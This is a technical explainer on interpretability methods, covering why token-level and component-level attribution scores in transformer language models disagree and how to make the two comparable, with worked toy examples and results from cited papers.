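# Why importance scores for input tokens and for internal components disagree in language models, and how to report both

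## What token scores and component scores measure

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of a text. Given "The capital of France is", a competent model puts most of the probability on "Paris". Interpretability researchers, who study how such models arrive at their outputs, have two standard ways to explain a single prediction. They can score each word of the prompt, such as "capital" or "France", or they can score the model's internal parts. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, treat both as attempts to find the elements of the computation responsible for a prediction.

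A researcher who computes both token scores and component scores would expect them to agree. If the most important component draws mostly on the word "France", then "France" should also get a high token score. Often the two sets of scores disagree, sometimes because one of the methods is broken. But they can also disagree when both methods work as designed, because of how transformers, the architecture behind most current language models, are built.

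### The parts of a transformer

Before a transformer processes text, a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes a vocabulary in which "Ralph" with a space in front is one token, while "Ralph" without the space becomes "R" and "alph". The model looks up a vector for each token, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. That vector is the starting value of the residual stream, a running sum at each token position to which every later part of the model adds its output. Because no part can overwrite the stream, a part can cancel an earlier part's output only by adding the negative of that output.

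At the last position, the model multiplies the finished sum by a matrix called the unembedding to get one number for each token in the vocabulary. These numbers are the logits, the raw scores of the candidate next tokens. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing each result by the total of the results.

Because the stream is a sum and the unembedding is linear, the logit of a candidate token $w$ is a sum as well:

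$$\text{logit}_w = x \cdot u_w \;+\; \sum_{\text{heads}} h \cdot u_w \;+\; \sum_{\text{neurons}} m \cdot u_w$$

Here $x$ is the starting vector of the last token, $h$ and $m$ are the outputs of single attention heads and neurons at the last position, and $u_w$ is the column of the unembedding that belongs to $w$. (Models also rescale the stream at various points. The sum holds as long as one treats the scale factors as constants.)

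Attention heads are the parts that move information from one position to another. Each head has four matrices. The query matrix produces a vector for the position that receives information, and the key matrix produces one for every position that could supply it. The match between query and key, after a softmax, gives the attention weights, which are positive and add up to one. The value matrix $W_V$ extracts a vector from each supplying position, and the output matrix $W_O$ converts the result into something the head can add to the stream. At position $i$ the head therefore adds a weighted sum of values:

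$$h_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\,(x_j W_V)\,W_O$$

where $a_{ij}$ is the attention weight from position $i$ to position $j$ and $x_j$ is the stream at position $j$. The sum stops at $i$ because a token cannot draw on tokens that come after it.

Neurons work on one position at a time. In many current models they have a gate, a design that Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, tried out in several versions. The most popular version goes by the name SwiGLU, and *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) lists Llama 3, DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2 among the open models with it. A gated neuron computes

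$$m = \sigma(x \cdot w_G)\;(x \cdot w_U)\;w_D$$

The gate projection $w_G$ and the up projection $w_U$ each reduce the stream to a single number. The neuron applies $\sigma$ (SiLU) to the gate value, which gives a result close to zero for strongly negative inputs and close to the input itself for large positive ones. It multiplies this result by the up value, scales a fixed vector $w_D$ (the down projection) by the product, and adds the scaled vector to the stream. A neuron therefore always writes along the same line, and only the amount and sign vary between prompts.

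### The two scores

A token score measures how much one input token matters to a chosen output, and a component score measures how much one attention head or neuron matters to it. Researchers call the first input attribution or feature attribution and the second component attribution. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) uses the notation $\phi_i(x)$ for the $i$-th token and $\gamma_k(x)$ for the $k$-th component. Both are defined for the same output $f(x)$, so the notation differs only in what is scored.

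For a head, "matters" has two common readings. The first is the head's direct contribution, the term $h \cdot u_w$ in the sum above. This takes little compute, since the model has already produced every $h$, but it leaves out whatever later heads and neurons do with the head's output. A head in an early layer can have a direct contribution of zero and still be indispensable. The second is the head's total effect. To measure it, researchers replace the head's output with something else (zeros, say), recompute everything downstream, and record how far the logit moves. This procedure is called activation patching, and in its plain form it requires one run of the model per component.

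We can score tokens in the same two ways. We can remove a token and rerun the model, or keep the original run and trace how much of the token's vector reached the logit.

### Content and routing

Both formulas above multiply a term that carries information by a term that sets how much of it gets through. Content is the information a head or neuron passes on. The value and output matrices carry it in a head, and the up and down projections carry it in a neuron. Routing is the choice of where to read and what to let through, which depends on the queries and keys in a head and on the gate in a neuron. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction and calls routing "control".

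For attention heads, this division exists in the mathematics. Elhage and colleagues describe which tokens a head moves information from as "completely separable" from what information it moves. Some heads in their small one-layer models raise the probability of "mind" after "keep … in", and of "bay" after "keep … at". In the first phrase, the attention weight depends on "keep" and "in", while the effect on the prediction, once the head attends to "keep", depends on "keep" and "mind". The head never combines all three words, so a head that promotes both phrases must also promote "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Elhage and colleagues report that such bugs are common.

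They also propose frozen attention, a method that uses this division. It runs the model once and records all the attention weights, then runs it again using those weights regardless of what the queries and keys would now produce. In a model made only of attention heads, the logits of the second run are a linear function of the tokens, so dividing the credit among the tokens is simple. However, only content can receive credit with this method.

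For neurons, the line between content and routing is closer to a convention. Both factors are projections of the same vector, and when the gate's input is large and positive, SiLU passes it on nearly unchanged, so the gate acts much like a second content factor. Shazeer also describes a "bilinear" variant with no activation function, in which the two factors are interchangeable, so calling one of them the gate is arbitrary. The split is still usable for SwiGLU neurons, but it is less reliable there than in heads.

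Calculus makes the division exact. Let $v_j = (x_j W_V) W_O \cdot u_w$ be what the value at position $j$ would be worth to the logit if the head attended to nothing else. If a small change in the prompt shifts both the values and the attention weights, the product rule gives

$$d\Big(\sum_j a_{ij} v_j\Big) \;=\; \underbrace{\sum_j a_{ij}\, dv_j}_{\text{content}} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_j v_j\, da_{ij}}_{\text{routing}}$$

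In the content term, the values $v$ change while attention $a$ stays fixed, and the routing term is the reverse. A gated neuron splits the same way, with the gate replacing $a$ and the up projection replacing $v$. Freezing attention keeps the content term and sets the routing term to zero.

The routing term has a property that matters later. Attention weights add up to one, so more attention for one token means less for the others. Jantsch and colleagues work out what happens when the match between query $i$ and key $j$ improves slightly, before the softmax. The head's contribution to the logit changes at the rate

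$$a_{ij}\,(v_j - \bar v_i)$$

where $\bar v_i$ is the average value under the current attention weights. Routing earns credit only where values differ. If a head swings all of its attention from one token to another that carries the same value, the logit stays put.

All this holds for small changes. Removing a token is a large one, and then a further term appears. If the weight goes from $a$ to $a + \Delta a$ and the value from $v$ to $v + \Delta v$, the product changes by

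$$a\,\Delta v \;+\; v\,\Delta a \;+\; \Delta a\,\Delta v$$

The last piece appears only when content and routing both change. Scoring methods differ in how they divide this joint effect between content and routing.

### A toy example

In this example, a prompt mentions two people and then contains a cue, a word that determines which of them the next token should name. Token A is the right name and token B is the wrong one. A reading head at the last position divides its attention between A and B. Per unit of attention, the value at A adds 4 logits to the answer and the value at B adds 0.

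Without the earlier head, the reading head would split its attention evenly. The earlier head copies information from the cue to the last position, where it enters the reading head's query and raises the attention on A from 0.5 to 0.9. Elhage and colleagues call this Q-composition. The earlier head adds nothing directly to the answer's logit, which is 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 0 = 3.6.

If the attention weights are frozen, token A gets a score of 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 and token B gets 0. The cue also gets 0, because its only effect was to change the attention weights, which are now constant. The scores add up to the logit.

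We next remove one token at a time by replacing it with zeros and rerunning the model. Without A, the logit is 0 regardless of the attention, so A scores 3.6. Without the cue, the attention falls back to 0.5 and the logit to 2.0, so the cue scores 1.6. The two scores add up to 5.2, which is more than the original logit of 3.6. The excess is the joint term, $\Delta a\,\Delta v$ = 0.4 × 4 = 1.6. This part of the logit needs both the cue and A, so removing either one eliminates it, and it is counted in full in both scores.

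As Zhang and colleagues note, missing interactions is a general weakness of direct removal. The usual remedy is the Shapley value from game theory, which adds the items one by one, records how much each raises the output, and averages over all orders. If A comes first, it raises the output by 2.0, and the cue then raises it by 1.6. If the cue comes first, it adds nothing, and A then adds 3.6. The averages are 2.8 for A and 0.8 for the cue, which again sum to 3.6. The joint 1.6 is split evenly because of a fairness requirement in the definition, not because of anything inside the model. Exact Shapley values also take a lot of computation, since the number of subsets doubles with every item, and twenty tokens already have more than a million.

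On the same run, the reading head has a direct contribution of 3.6. Zeroing it takes the logit to 0, so its total effect is also 3.6. The earlier head has a direct contribution of 0, but zeroing it returns the attention to 0.5, so its total effect is 1.6.

| | Attention frozen / direct contribution | Removed alone / total effect | Averaged over both orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token A | 3.6 | 3.6 | 2.8 |
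| Cue token | 0 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Token B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reading head | 3.6 | 3.6 | 2.8 |
| Earlier head | 0 | 1.6 | 0.8 |

Within any one column of the table, the token and head scores agree perfectly. They can disagree when the token scores come from one column and the component scores from another, even though every number is correct. Mixing columns is easy to do because, as Zhang and colleagues complain, separate research communities developed the two families of methods with little contact. With frozen attention for the tokens and total effects for the heads, the cue scores 0, while a head that only carries the cue scores 1.6. The model then seems to rely on a head to fetch a word that makes no difference. The mismatch can also run the other way. With removal for the tokens and direct contribution for the heads, the cue scores 1.6 and the head that carries it scores 0.

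In real prompts, the same token usually supplies both a key and a value, so it can receive both kinds of credit in one head. Its information also reaches the last position through many heads at once. The rows are therefore unlikely to pair off as they do here.

### Testing a ranking

Several sets of scores can be defensible for the same prediction, so researchers want a test that does not depend on any of them. Jantsch and colleagues use two tests, disruption and recovery. For disruption, they replace the embeddings of the top-ranked tokens with zeros and measure the change in the probability of the correct next token. If the ranking is good, the probability falls sharply. For recovery, they zero everything except the top-ranked tokens, and the probability remains high if the ranking is good. They also run both tests on components (heads and neurons). They vary how many items they remove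 or keep and report the area under the resulting curve, so a good ranking has a small area for disruption and a large one for recovery.

Raw disruption and recovery scores need a baseline for comparison. Jantsch and colleagues report that in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a random ranking of the tokens gets a disruption of 14.22 and a recovery of 22.78 on Known 1000, a set of factual sentences to complete. On IMDb film reviews it gets 84.44 and 85.93, presumably because sentiment is spread over so many words that losing a few changes little. A disruption of 70 would therefore be much worse than random on the first task but better than random on the second. Recovery can also exceed 100 for components, because a ranking may leave out heads and neurons that suppress the answer.

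Both tests let attention change when the model is rerun, so they evaluate even a frozen-attention ranking on effects that include routing. In the toy example, that ranking puts A first and leaves the cue and B tied at zero. The disruption test can't separate the cue from B, because removing A takes the logit to 0 and it stays there whichever token is removed next. The recovery test can, because the logit is 2.0 with A alone and stays at 2.0 when B is added, but rises to 3.6 when the cue is added. Both tests depend only on the order of the scores, not their size, so one-at-a-time removal and the Shapley value get identical results even though they give the cue 1.6 and 0.8 respectively.

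The toy example shows that two correct maps can disagree because of the split between content and routing. There is some evidence that this also happens in real models, since Jantsch and colleagues found that token rankings and component rankings do best at different weightings of content against routing. But a mismatch in a real model can also have more ordinary causes, such as two scores computed for slightly different outputs, or a poor approximation in one of them. It is unclear how much of the disagreement in real models comes from the split between content and routing.

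## Asking both scores the same question

Before attributing a mismatch to content and routing, a researcher has to check that the two scores measure the same thing. Every score depends on choices that software often makes by default: which output to explain, what replaces a removed item, what counts as one item, and how to scale the results. A difference in any of these can produce a mismatch by itself.

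### The target

The target is the quantity that a score explains. For the prompt "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to", which a good model completes with "Mary", the target could be the logit for "Mary", the difference between the logits for "Mary" and "John", or the probability of "Mary".

Suppose the two names are equally likely and every other word has negligible probability. The token "gave" raises the logits of both names by 2, because a person usually comes next. A head lowers John's logit by 1 and does nothing else.

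| | Mary's logit | Mary's logit minus John's | Mary's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token raises both names by 2 | +2 | 0 | stays at 0.50 |
| Head lowers John by 1 | 0 | +1 | 0.50 to 0.73 |

If we score tokens on the logit and heads on the difference, "gave" gets a 2 and the heads that carry its effect get a 0, so the model appears to depend on a word that none of its heads use.

The probability in the first row stays the same only because the names hold all of the probability. If other words held half of it at the start, Mary would begin at 0.25 and rise to 0.44. A probability score therefore mixes whether the model produces a name with which name it produces. It also depends heavily on the starting point. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that the same change of 2 logits can change the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40.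 With two candidates, an increase of 2 logits can raise the answer's probability from 0.27 to 0.73, or from 0.99 to 0.999.

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, measured how much the choice of target matters. They gave GPT-2 XL factual prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" and swapped in a different subject. Then they restored the original neuron outputs at one token position at a time, in five neighbouring layers at once. With probability as the target, the last token of the subject had 4.33 times the effect of the middle tokens. With the logit difference, the ratio was only 1.22. When they added random noise to the subject instead of swapping it, the ratios were 1.74 and 0.77 respectively, so the choice of target even changed which position had the larger effect.

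Both papers favour the logit difference. It also suits a comparison of tokens and components, because it splits into direct contributions just as a single logit does, with $u_w - u_f$ replacing $u_w$, where $f$ is the rival token. But it can grow just because the rival's logit falls. An intervention that simply damages the model will often lower the logit of a rival that had a high probability, which looks like support for the answer. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise checking the two logits separately. Probability can't fall below zero, so it barely changes when a head suppresses an already unlikely answer.

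### Why this token rather than that one

Token scores for a logit difference give a contrastive explanation, meaning they explain why the model preferred one token to a particular alternative. Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, adapted three token methods to produce such explanations and called the alternative the foil. In one of their examples, GPT-2 continues "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking". If we ask only why the model chose "barking", a common gradient method usually gives the top score to the last word, "from". This is reasonable, since "from" rules out every verb without "-ing", but it explains little about the choice of "barking" in particular. The word that stands out is "dog" when the foil is "crying" and "stop" when the foil is "walking".

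Yin and Neubig tested this more broadly with pairs of sentences in which a known word determines the correct grammatical form. In "Many teenagers were helping themselves", for instance, "teenagers" rules out "herself". Contrastive scores pointed to the known word more often than ordinary scores, which did not always beat random numbers. For most methods, the advantage of contrastive scores grew with the distance between the known word and the prediction.

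*Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues, 2023) introduces ALTI-Logit, a method that traces a logit difference back to the prompt. At each layer, it splits what the attention heads add to the difference according to the positions they read from. Each of those positions can hold a mixture of several input tokens, so the method estimates each token's share and divides the credit accordingly. In the paper's example, the word "upon" makes up half of a vector that contributes 10 logits and a quarter of another that contributes 4, so it receives 5 + 1 = 6. ALTI-Logit holds the attention weights fixed, so it gives tokens no credit for influencing where the heads attend. It also leaves out what the neurons add.

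Their main example is "A report about the Impressionists", after which GPT-2 Small prefers "has" to "have" by 3.1 logits. The verb has to agree with "report", but the plural "Impressionists" comes right before it. ALTI-Logit attributes the preference to "report". Three other contrastive methods (two based on gradients and one on erasing tokens) did not, and they also disagreed with one another. All four had the same target, so sharing a target removes one source of disagreement but leaves others.

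Over a set of such sentences, with a distracting noun before the verb, ALTI-Logit scored 0.95 in GPT-2 Small. The score is 1 if a method always ranks the grammatically decisive word first, 0.5 if it always ranks it second, and so on. The best of the gradient and erasure methods scored 0.62, and a random ranking scores 0.49. But when the choice was between "also" and "ever" after a phrase like "Even Danielle", ALTI-Logit scored 0.42, below the 0.60 of a random ranking. These tests also compare a ranking with the rules of English. A model might get the verb right for some other reason, and a method that correctly showed this would score lower.

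### The reference

A score also depends on what we compare an item with. Imagine a head that adds 5 logits to the answer on our prompt, 4 on average over many texts, and 5 on a slightly altered prompt. Its importance is 5 if we replace its output with zeros, 1 if we replace it with the average, and 0 if we replace it with its output on the altered prompt. All three scores are correct, but they measure different things. The first measures everything the head contributes, the second measures what is unusual about its contribution on this prompt, and the third measures only what depends on the altered words.

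Token methods often replace what they remove with zeros. Yin and Neubig, for example, erase a token by setting its embedding to zero. Component methods more often substitute activations from an altered prompt. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts interpretability techniques for non-experts, describes the usual form of activation patching, in which researchers run the model on "The Colosseum is in", replace the activation at one layer and position with the one from "The Eiffel Tower is in", and check whether the answer moves from "Rome" towards "Paris".

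Heimersheim and Nanda prefer this to zeros because a zero has no special meaning inside the model, and because two similar prompts let us vary one fact while holding the others constant. The disadvantage is that patching misses components that handle what the prompts have in common. In their example, patching between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of" finds components that deal with Merkel and Biden, but misses any that recognise a political leader or make the model answer with a country, because those produce the same output in both runs.

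Suppose we zero the token "leader" and the model no longer answers correctly. The word gets a high token score, while the heads that read it get component scores of zero. The scores disagree because the altered prompt still contained "leader", not because of routing. To find those heads, we need a second pair of prompts that differ in this word. Heimersheim and Nanda give such a pair for another fact, "The Colosseum is in the city of" and "The Colosseum is in the country of", which locates the components that determine which attribute the model recalls.

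The result can depend heavily on which word is altered. In the John and Mary task, Zhang and Nanda looked for three heads that copy the right name into the answer. When they replaced the second "John" with "Mary", they detected one of the three. When they instead changed the two names at the start of the sentence, they found all three with almost every variant of their method.

We can also use the altered prompt for the token scores, by replacing the embeddings of "Angela Merkel" with those of "Joe Biden" instead of zeroing them. Both scores then have the same reference, and "leader" scores zero in both maps. This agreement is useful as long as nobody takes the zero to mean that the word has no effect on the model's output.

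An unrealistic reference can also disturb routing itself. On normal prompts, the three copying heads give 0.58 of their attention to the right name on average. Replacing the second "John" with "Mary" preserves this pattern but swaps the names' roles. When Zhang and Nanda instead added noise to the embedding of the second "John", attention split almost evenly between the names, at 0.26 and 0.21. A component score computed this way partly measures how the model responds to input unlike anything in its training. Zhang and Nanda have the same concern about ablations, including zeroing.

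### Units and scale

A gradient method produces one number for each dimension of a token's vector, then combines them into a single score. Suppose the embedding is (1, 1) and the gradient of the target is (3, −3). Multiplying the two vectors dimension by dimension and adding the results gives 3 − 3 = 0. The L1 norm of the gradient, which adds up the absolute values, gives 6. The first score estimates how much the token contributes to the target, and the second estimates how sensitive the target is to the token, so the same token can come last in one ranking and first in the other.

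A norm also has no sign, so it doesn't distinguish a word that pushes against the answer from one that supports it. A component's direct contribution, however, can be negative. Comparing the two directly will make words that suppress the answer look like evidence for it. Using signed scores for both tokens and components avoids this, as does using absolute values for both if only the size matters.

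We have to decide whether to treat a head as one item or as one item per position. Zhang and Nanda replace a head's output at all positions at once, but one can also patch each position separately. If a head supports the answer through one position and opposes it through another, the joint score can be close to zero even though both separate scores are large. The direct contribution counts only the last position.

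A head's score at the position of "report" is a different quantity from the token score of "report". In a later layer, the stream at that position also contains information from the words before it, so ALTI-Logit has to estimate the mixture.

Finally, researchers usually rescale the scores before plotting them. If three tokens score 6, 3 and −5, dividing by the maximum gives 1, 0.5 and −0.83, while dividing by the total, which is 4, gives 1.5, 0.75 and −1.25. The order is the same, but if a token map is scaled the first way and a component map the second, some differences between them will come only from the scaling. Dividing by the total also makes the scores huge when the total is close to zero, and flips every sign when it is negative. Shares of a total also depend on how many items there are. A top token with 40% of the credit and a top head with 3% may be equally remarkable if the prompt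 has ten tokens and the model has a thousand heads.

Zhang and Nanda use a scale that works better for this comparison. They divide a patch's effect by the gap in logit difference between the original and altered prompts, so 0 means the patch did nothing and 1 means it fully restored the original behaviour. We can put tokens on the same scale by restoring them one at a time in the altered prompt. As with one-at-a-time removal in the toy example, the individual scores need not add up to the total effect.

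### Attention sinks

A token can dominate an attention map without being very informative. Many models place a special marker before the text, and heads often direct much of their attention to it when the other tokens contain little information relevant to them. Researchers call such a token an attention sink.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran into this in *ADAG* when they traced which input tokens activate the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. In the later layers, most of the credit went to the opening marker. They suspect that attention sinks are the cause, since neurons in these layers depend on attention for information from elsewhere in the text. They exclude the marker from all their token profiles. In the resulting map, the eight preceding tokens explain a neuron's activation well only in the first three layers. After those layers, more of the credit goes to earlier tokens.

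Excluding a token changes the scale of a map. Suppose the marker scores 6, "report" 3 and "about" 1, which are 60%, 30% and 10% of the total. Without the marker, "report" rises to 75% and "about" to 25%, although the model hasn't changed and the two words still rank in the same order. The remaining scores also add up to only 4 of the original 10 units. If the component map still covers all 10, the two maps no longer add up to the same total.

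The marker's score also depends on the reference. A method that compares the marker with zeros can give it a lot of credit. If the reference is an altered prompt, the marker is the same in both prompts and, as the first token, is unaffected by anything after it. Its stream is therefore identical in both runs at every layer, and its score is exactly zero. So a token map that gives the marker a lot of credit and a component map that gives it none may differ only in their reference.

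Leaving the marker out of the map is also different from deleting it from the prompt. Deletion forces every head to spread its attention over the remaining tokens, which changes the routing throughout the model. It is safer to score the prompt with the marker in place, note how much credit the marker received, and then drop it from the map.

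## Scoring the input tokens

Two token scores with the same target, reference and scale can still disagree because their methods treat attention differently. Some methods hold the attention weights constant, while others pass credit back into the queries and keys. Before comparing a token score with a component score, a researcher has to know whether the method credits content (the information attention moves), routing (which positions it moves information between) or both.

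### Attention weights and rollout

The simplest token score is the attention weight at the last position, averaged over heads and layers. It measures how much the last position attends to each token, but not what information the heads move from that token. In the toy example, it gives token B a score of 0.1, although B's value adds nothing to the answer. The weights also don't depend on the target, so the explanation would be the same for "Mary" and "John".

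After a few layers, each position also holds a mixture of tokens, so attention to a position is no longer attention to the word that stands there. Attention rollout corrects for this by multiplying the attention matrices of successive layers. Jin, Dong and Li (2026), in *RIFT*, use the common form, which also accounts for the residual stream:

$$\text{rollout} = W_L W_{L-1} \cdots W_1, \qquad W_\ell = \tfrac12\,(\bar A^{\ell} + I)$$

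Here $\bar A^\ell$ is the attention matrix of layer $\ell$, averaged over heads, and the identity matrix $I$ represents the part of the residual stream that stays at the same position. To score token $s$ for the answer position $t$, we multiply the weights along each route from $s$ to $t$ through the layers, then add up these products over all routes.

Early tokens have far more of these routes. In a model with 28 layers, 28 routes lead to the answer position from the token just before it, and about 3 × 10²⁷ from a token 100 places back. If all weights were equal, rollout would rank the tokens from earliest to latest. Real weights aren't equal, but Jin and colleagues still found rank correlations between −0.91 and −0.54 between rollout scores and closeness to the answer, across nine sets of prompts for Qwen3 and Llama 3.2 models. A related score called attention flow treats the weights as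 pipe capacities and computes the largest flow from a token to the answer. The resulting scores mostly reflect how early a token comes. In the Qwen3 models, they ranked the tokens in exact order of appearance in 383 of 384 prompts.

### Gradients

Input × gradient multiplies each token's vector by the slope of the target $f$ at that vector:

$$s_j = x_j \cdot \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}$$

The gradient passes through the values as well as the queries and keys, so this method credits both content and routing. It works well if the target changes roughly linearly as the token's vector shrinks to zero. The softmax in an attention head is not linear, because it saturates once the head gives nearly all its attention to one token. Small changes in the match between query and key then hardly change the attention weights.

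In the toy example, the cue raises A's match relative to B's by 2.2, which increases the attention on A from 0.5 to 0.9 and adds 1.6 logits. Input × gradient multiplies that 2.2 by the slope at the end point, 4 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.36, so it credits the cue with only 0.79. If the cue had raised the attention to 0.999, it would have added 2.0 logits and received a credit of 0.03. Input × gradient therefore gives a token little credit for routing when it pushes a head's attention close to 1.

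Integrated gradients avoids this by averaging the slope along a straight path from a reference input $x'$ to the real one:

$$s_j = (x_j - x'_j) \cdot \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}\big(x' + \alpha\,(x - x')\big)\, d\alpha$$

If we moved only the cue along this path, we would recover its full effect of 1.6 logits. Usually, we move all tokens together, which divides the joint effect of the cue and A between them. The scores then add up to the difference in the target between the real input and the reference. This requires many gradient computations, most of them at blends of real and reference vectors that no text would produce.

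In practice, integrated gradients has done poorly on transformers. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compared its scores with the effect of removing single tokens in BERT, an older model, trained here to classify film reviews, and found correlations of −0.05 and 0.00 on two datasets. Saturation is probably not the only reason. In *AttnLRP*, Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024) blame noise, because the gradients of a deep network can change erratically between nearly identical inputs.

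### Relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the target's value at the output and hands it back layer by layer, so that the total stays the same. At a linear layer, every input receives credit in proportion to what it contributed:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{x_i W_{ij}}{\sum_k x_k W_{kj}}\, R_j$$

If two inputs contributed 3 and 1 to an output that holds 8 units of credit, they get 6 and 2. (Software adds a tiny constant to the denominator to prevent division by zero.)

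An attention head multiplies weights by values, and this rule does not determine how to divide the credit between them. CP-LRP, a 2022 variant, treats the attention weights as constants and assigns all the credit to the values, so it credits only content, as ALTI-Logit does. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) points out that early code for LRP on transformers applied the LRP rules only inside the attention blocks and not through the neurons. Two maps with the same label may therefore come from different methods.

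AttnLRP gives the weights a share. Wherever two factors multiply, each gets half of the credit, which is the Shapley value when the reference is zero. The weights' half then has to pass back through the softmax. If $z_{ij}$ is the match between query $i$ and key $j$ before the softmax, the rule is

$$R_{z_{ij}} = z_{ij}\Big(R_{a_{ij}} - a_{ij} \sum_k R_{a_{ik}}\Big)$$

and the query and the key split the result equally.

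Routing still ends up with much less than half of the credit. In the toy example, the reading head's 3.6 logits split into 1.8 for the values and 1.8 for the weights, but only 0.4 of the weights' share passes through the softmax. A bias term absorbs the remaining 1.4. Achtibat and colleagues justify this term by noting that a softmax produces positive weights even when all its inputs are zero, so the inputs can't account for all of its output. The 0.4 is also half of the 0.79 from input × gradient. Both methods use the slope at the end point, so AttnLRP also gives routing very little credit when a head saturates.

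AttnLRP beat the frozen-attention variant in every comparison in its 2024 paper. For Llama 2, Achtibat and colleagues replaced tokens from most to least relevant and in the reverse order, then measured the area between the two resulting curves. For the question-answering models, they checked how often the top-ranked token was inside the known answer. This second test assumes that the model relies only on the words in the answer, which they admit is not entirely accurate.

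| | Llama 2 7B, IMDb (area) | Llama 2 7B, Wikipedia (area) | Mixtral 8x7B, SQuAD v2 (top token in answer) | Flan-T5-XL, SQuAD v2 (top token in answer) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout | −0.64 | −3.49 | 5% | 2% |
| Input × gradient | 0.12 | 0.18 | 56% | 60% |
| Integrated gradients | 1.23 | 4.05 | 68% | 10% |
| LRP, frozen attention | 1.72 | 7.85 | 50% | 91% |
| AttnLRP | 2.50 | 10.93 | 96% | 94% |

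The gap is very large for Mixtral and small for Flan-T5. Achtibat and colleagues attribute this to Mixtral's architecture, which has gated neurons and expert layers, where a softmax decides which of several sub-networks process a token. They describe Flan-T5 as using only standard attention layers. Much of Mixtral's gain, the largest in the table, may therefore come from credit that flows through the experts and gates, so it is not evidence that a token score needs to credit attention routing.

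Later work has not settled which method is better. In BERT, You and colleagues found that the frozen-attention variant's scores agreed much better with the effect of removing single tokens on SST, a set of film-review sentences (a correlation of 0.52, against 0.22 for AttnLRP). On the longer IMDb reviews, the two were nearly equal, at 0.26 and 0.25. When they removed tokens in order of relevance instead, AttnLRP did slightly better on SST and the frozen variant on IMDb. BERT is small and has neither experts nor gated neurons, so these results don't contradict the ones for Mixtral.

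The SST result is odd because removing a token also changes the attention weights, so one would expect a method that credits routing to predict the effect better. You et al. suspect that the softmax rule credits routing so inaccurately that giving it no credit works better. Freezing the attention helped most in the middle and later layers, and they think AttnLRP's rule can be the better choice in earlier ones.

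They also show that the equal split depends on how the software groups a calculation. If a program computes 2 × 3 × 4 = 24 by first multiplying 2 by 3, the 4 gets 12 units of credit and the other two factors get 6 each. If it first multiplies 3 by 4, the 2 gets 12 and the others get 6 each. The product is the same either way, and so is the effect of removing any one factor. To see whether this matters in practice, You and colleagues built two image classifiers with identical weights and outputs but a different order of multiplication inside attention. AttnLRP's scores for the two correlated at only 0.79. These networks had no softmax, which fixes the order in a normal transformer, so the experiment shows a flaw in the rule but doesn't show that any particular map is wrong.

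Jantsch and colleagues let the researcher set how much credit goes to content and how much to routing, rather than having the rule fix the split.

### DePass

We can also trace content forwards. Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DePass*, split the stream at every position into one part per input token. At the start, each position consists entirely of its own token. The model then runs with the recorded attention weights, and each head moves the parts separately:

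$$o_{i,m} = \sum_{j} a_{ij}\, x_{j,m}\, W_V W_O$$

where $x_{j,m}$ is the part of position $j$ that comes from token $m$. At the end, the unembedding turns each part into a number of logits, and these add up exactly to the original logit. In one example, a prompt about an artist who lives in Berlin leads to the answer "Germany", and "capital" scores 5.27 and "Berlin" 3.48.

In the attention heads, then, DePass credits content only. For neurons the picture is less clean, because a neuron's output is not a sum over the parts of its input. DePass keeps the neuron's activation as it was and divides its output among the tokens. It computes how strongly each token's part matches the neuron's input weights, exponentiates the matches, and gives each token its share of the total. As a result, a token whose match is zero still gets something. If one token has a match of 2 and ten others have 0, the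 single relevant token receives 42% and the other ten divide 58%. The same holds for a token that pushes against the neuron. (The paper's appendix compares this with other ways of dividing.)

Hong and colleagues tested DePass on Llama 2 13B with factual prompts and with sentences like the John and Mary example. Removing the tokens it ranked highest lowered the probability of the answer substantially more than removing those ranked highest by three gradient methods and three attention methods. On recovery, all the methods did about equally well, with the attention methods slightly better. The baselines did not include relevance propagation, so we can't tell from these tests how DePass compares with other methods that freeze attention.

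DePass can also explain targets other than a logit. In one experiment, Hong and colleagues gave Llama 2 7B false information along with a question, and its accuracy dropped from 58% to 10%. They then used DePass to find the tokens that contributed most to the output of a classifier they had trained to detect untruthful internal states. Masking those tokens raised accuracy to 43%, compared with 26% for an earlier method that masks tokens according to their own internal states. On multiple-choice questions with Qwen2 models, however, the earlier method did better.

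### Removing tokens

Removal needs no theory of how credit flows. As in the toy example, the score is the difference that token $j$ makes:

$$s_j = f(x) - f(x_{\setminus j})$$

Everything downstream reacts, so the score includes both content and routing. It can also count an interaction more than once, as it did with the cue and A. In the product 2 × 3 × 4, it counts the full 24 three times, once for each factor.

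Removing one word at a time can instead understate the importance of redundant words. If a review calls a film "dull" and "boring", removing either word may change little, so both get a low score. This seems to matter in practice. When You et al. removed words from IMDb reviews in order of relevance, a ranking based on single removals did worse than frozen-attention LRP, scoring 3.14 against 6.75. The same study also used correlation with single-removal scores to evaluate LRP.

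The token-replacement effects used to judge scoring methods are also noisy. Jin and colleagues replaced a token with a random one of the same kind, such as one filler word with another, then repeated the test with a different replacement. The rank correlation between the two sets of effects was only 0.59 to 0.71. A scoring method that correlates at 0.6 with the effects of a single replacement may therefore predict them about as well as a second replacement would. Removal is also slow because it takes one run of the model per token.

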